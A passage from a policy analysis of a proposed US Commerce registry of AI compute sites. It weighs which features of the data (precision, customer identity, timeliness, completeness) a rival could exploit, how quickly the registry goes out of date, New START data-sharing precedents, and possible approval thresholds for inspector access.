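Removing other features of the registry would protect much more than removing 99.5% of its entries:

| What Commerce leaves out | What a rival could no longer learn |
|---|---|
| Precision: a county instead of an address | Where the small sites are |
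| Customer identity | Which site serves the defence ministry, and that Quill depends on Alder |
| Timeliness: readings appear a year late | What each site is doing now |
| Breadth: power readings are in a separate file with no site names | How busy each site is, unless the size of the load identifies it |
| Completeness: some sites are missing, and nobody says how many | The national total, and whether the country has a substitute for site 1 |

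Which feature matters most depends on the secret. For site 1, timely power readings matter much more than precision, because someone with satellite images needs only the county to find a building that draws up to 100 MW. For site 7, precision matters more than timely readings, because the readings are of little use to a rival that can't find the site or doesn't know who rents it. Completeness matters most to a rival that wants to know what the country could still do after an attack.

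Breadth makes the other features more dangerous because it lets a rival connect the customer, the place and the activity. The Justice Department's threshold for mixed datasets follows the same reasoning. A comparable rule for compute data would treat an entry that lists both an address and a customer at least as strictly as the more sensitive of the two.

### How quickly does a registry go out of date?

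A stolen registry also loses value as the country adds chips. If nobody retires old hardware, the share of the country's computing power that the registry still covers is

share covered = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^years

| Age of the registry | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |
| 1 year | 40% | 25% |
| 2 years | 16% | 6% |
| 3 years | 6% | 2% |

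The total stays useful for longer than this suggests, because a rival can adjust it for expected growth. Suppose a rival stole the figure of 200,000 chips and believed that the number grew two- to threefold each year. It would estimate 400,000 to 600,000 chips after one year and 800,000 to 1.8 million after two. If outsiders could estimate the total to within a factor of 1.4 from satellite images, the rival's estimate would be more precise than theirs for about 20 months.

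The parts of an entry go out of date at different rates. Addresses stay accurate longer than chip counts, because owners replace chips more often than buildings. A customer's name stays accurate until the customer moves. A power reading is useless within weeks as a guide to a site's current activity, but it remains evidence of what the site was doing at the time.

Publishing the figures late would therefore hide a company's plans better than its past activity. If Alder's power readings came out a year late, a rival couldn't use them to predict Quill's next release but could still estimate how much computing went into the last one.

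The bulk data rule makes a similar distinction for people. If a seller markets data as belonging to ordinary government employees, the rule protects it for two years after they leave, but it sets no such limit for former senior officials. A rule for compute data could likewise protect power readings for a year or two and the addresses of military clusters for as long as the clusters are there.

### What nuclear rivals told each other

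The arms control treaty New START is a precedent in which the level of detail depended mainly on who received the data. It limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired on 5 February 2026. Both countries had to maintain a database of those weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics, and inspectors could check it on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017).

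Under New START, the public saw mainly totals. *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), an American fact sheet, listed 1,737 American warheads on 812 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,492 Russian warheads on 494. Each country could publish more about its own forces, but both had to agree to any joint release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*.

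Under the first START treaty, the public could learn much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* explains that the published totals came from a much larger unclassified document that the two countries exchanged twice a year, with details of each weapon and facility. The United States didn't publish the document, reportedly because Russia objected, but would give a copy to anyone who asked. It was far more detailed than the list of silos in Smith's puzzle.

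Each side therefore routinely gave its rival the details, while the public normally got the totals. Each needed the other's data to check that it was obeying the treaty, and each got the same kind of data in return. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sending its twice-yearly update and its notices about the status and location of its nuclear forces, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Sharing the records had become harder to justify because Russia was no longer meeting its own obligations, even though the records were no more numerous or precise than before.

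Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) noted that the expiry left the two countries without a limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the treaty still had no replacement. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

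Commerce's registry would involve no such bargain, so if China stole it, China would learn where American chips are abroad and give nothing in return. A published total would also reveal more about chips than it did about missiles, because one data centre can hold half of a country's computing power, and a total dominated by one site can fail the p% rule. But if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, each might have to give the other the kind of registry it would now try to hide.

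### Has anyone set a level for compute data?

The rules and proposals discussed so far use thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal or the EU's 500 kW, to determine who has to report. None of these thresholds marks the point at which the collected reports become sensitive.

Neither section 1.7(e) nor Article 36 of China's secrecy law sets a threshold number of records, and the June version of the Chip Security Act sets no limit on detail. A threshold may still exist, because an agency could have set one in a classification guide that the public can't read.

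If Commerce builds the record, it could adapt the Justice Department's approach by ranking types of data first and choosing round numbers afterwards. For example:

- An inspector may look up any single address without special approval, unless the site has a defence or intelligence customer.
- A request that covers more than ten buildings needs approval, however many chips they contain.
- Defence and intelligence customers' names, and more than one month of power readings for any site, need approval in any quantity.

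The limit of ten buildings could just as well be five or 20. Counting buildings rather than chips matters more, because otherwise a long list of chips in one hall would look more dangerous than a short list of hidden sites. Commerce would also have to add up each person's requests over time, or an inspector could collect data on the whole country ten buildings at a time. Even then, the limits would apply only to people who use Commerce's copy of the data.
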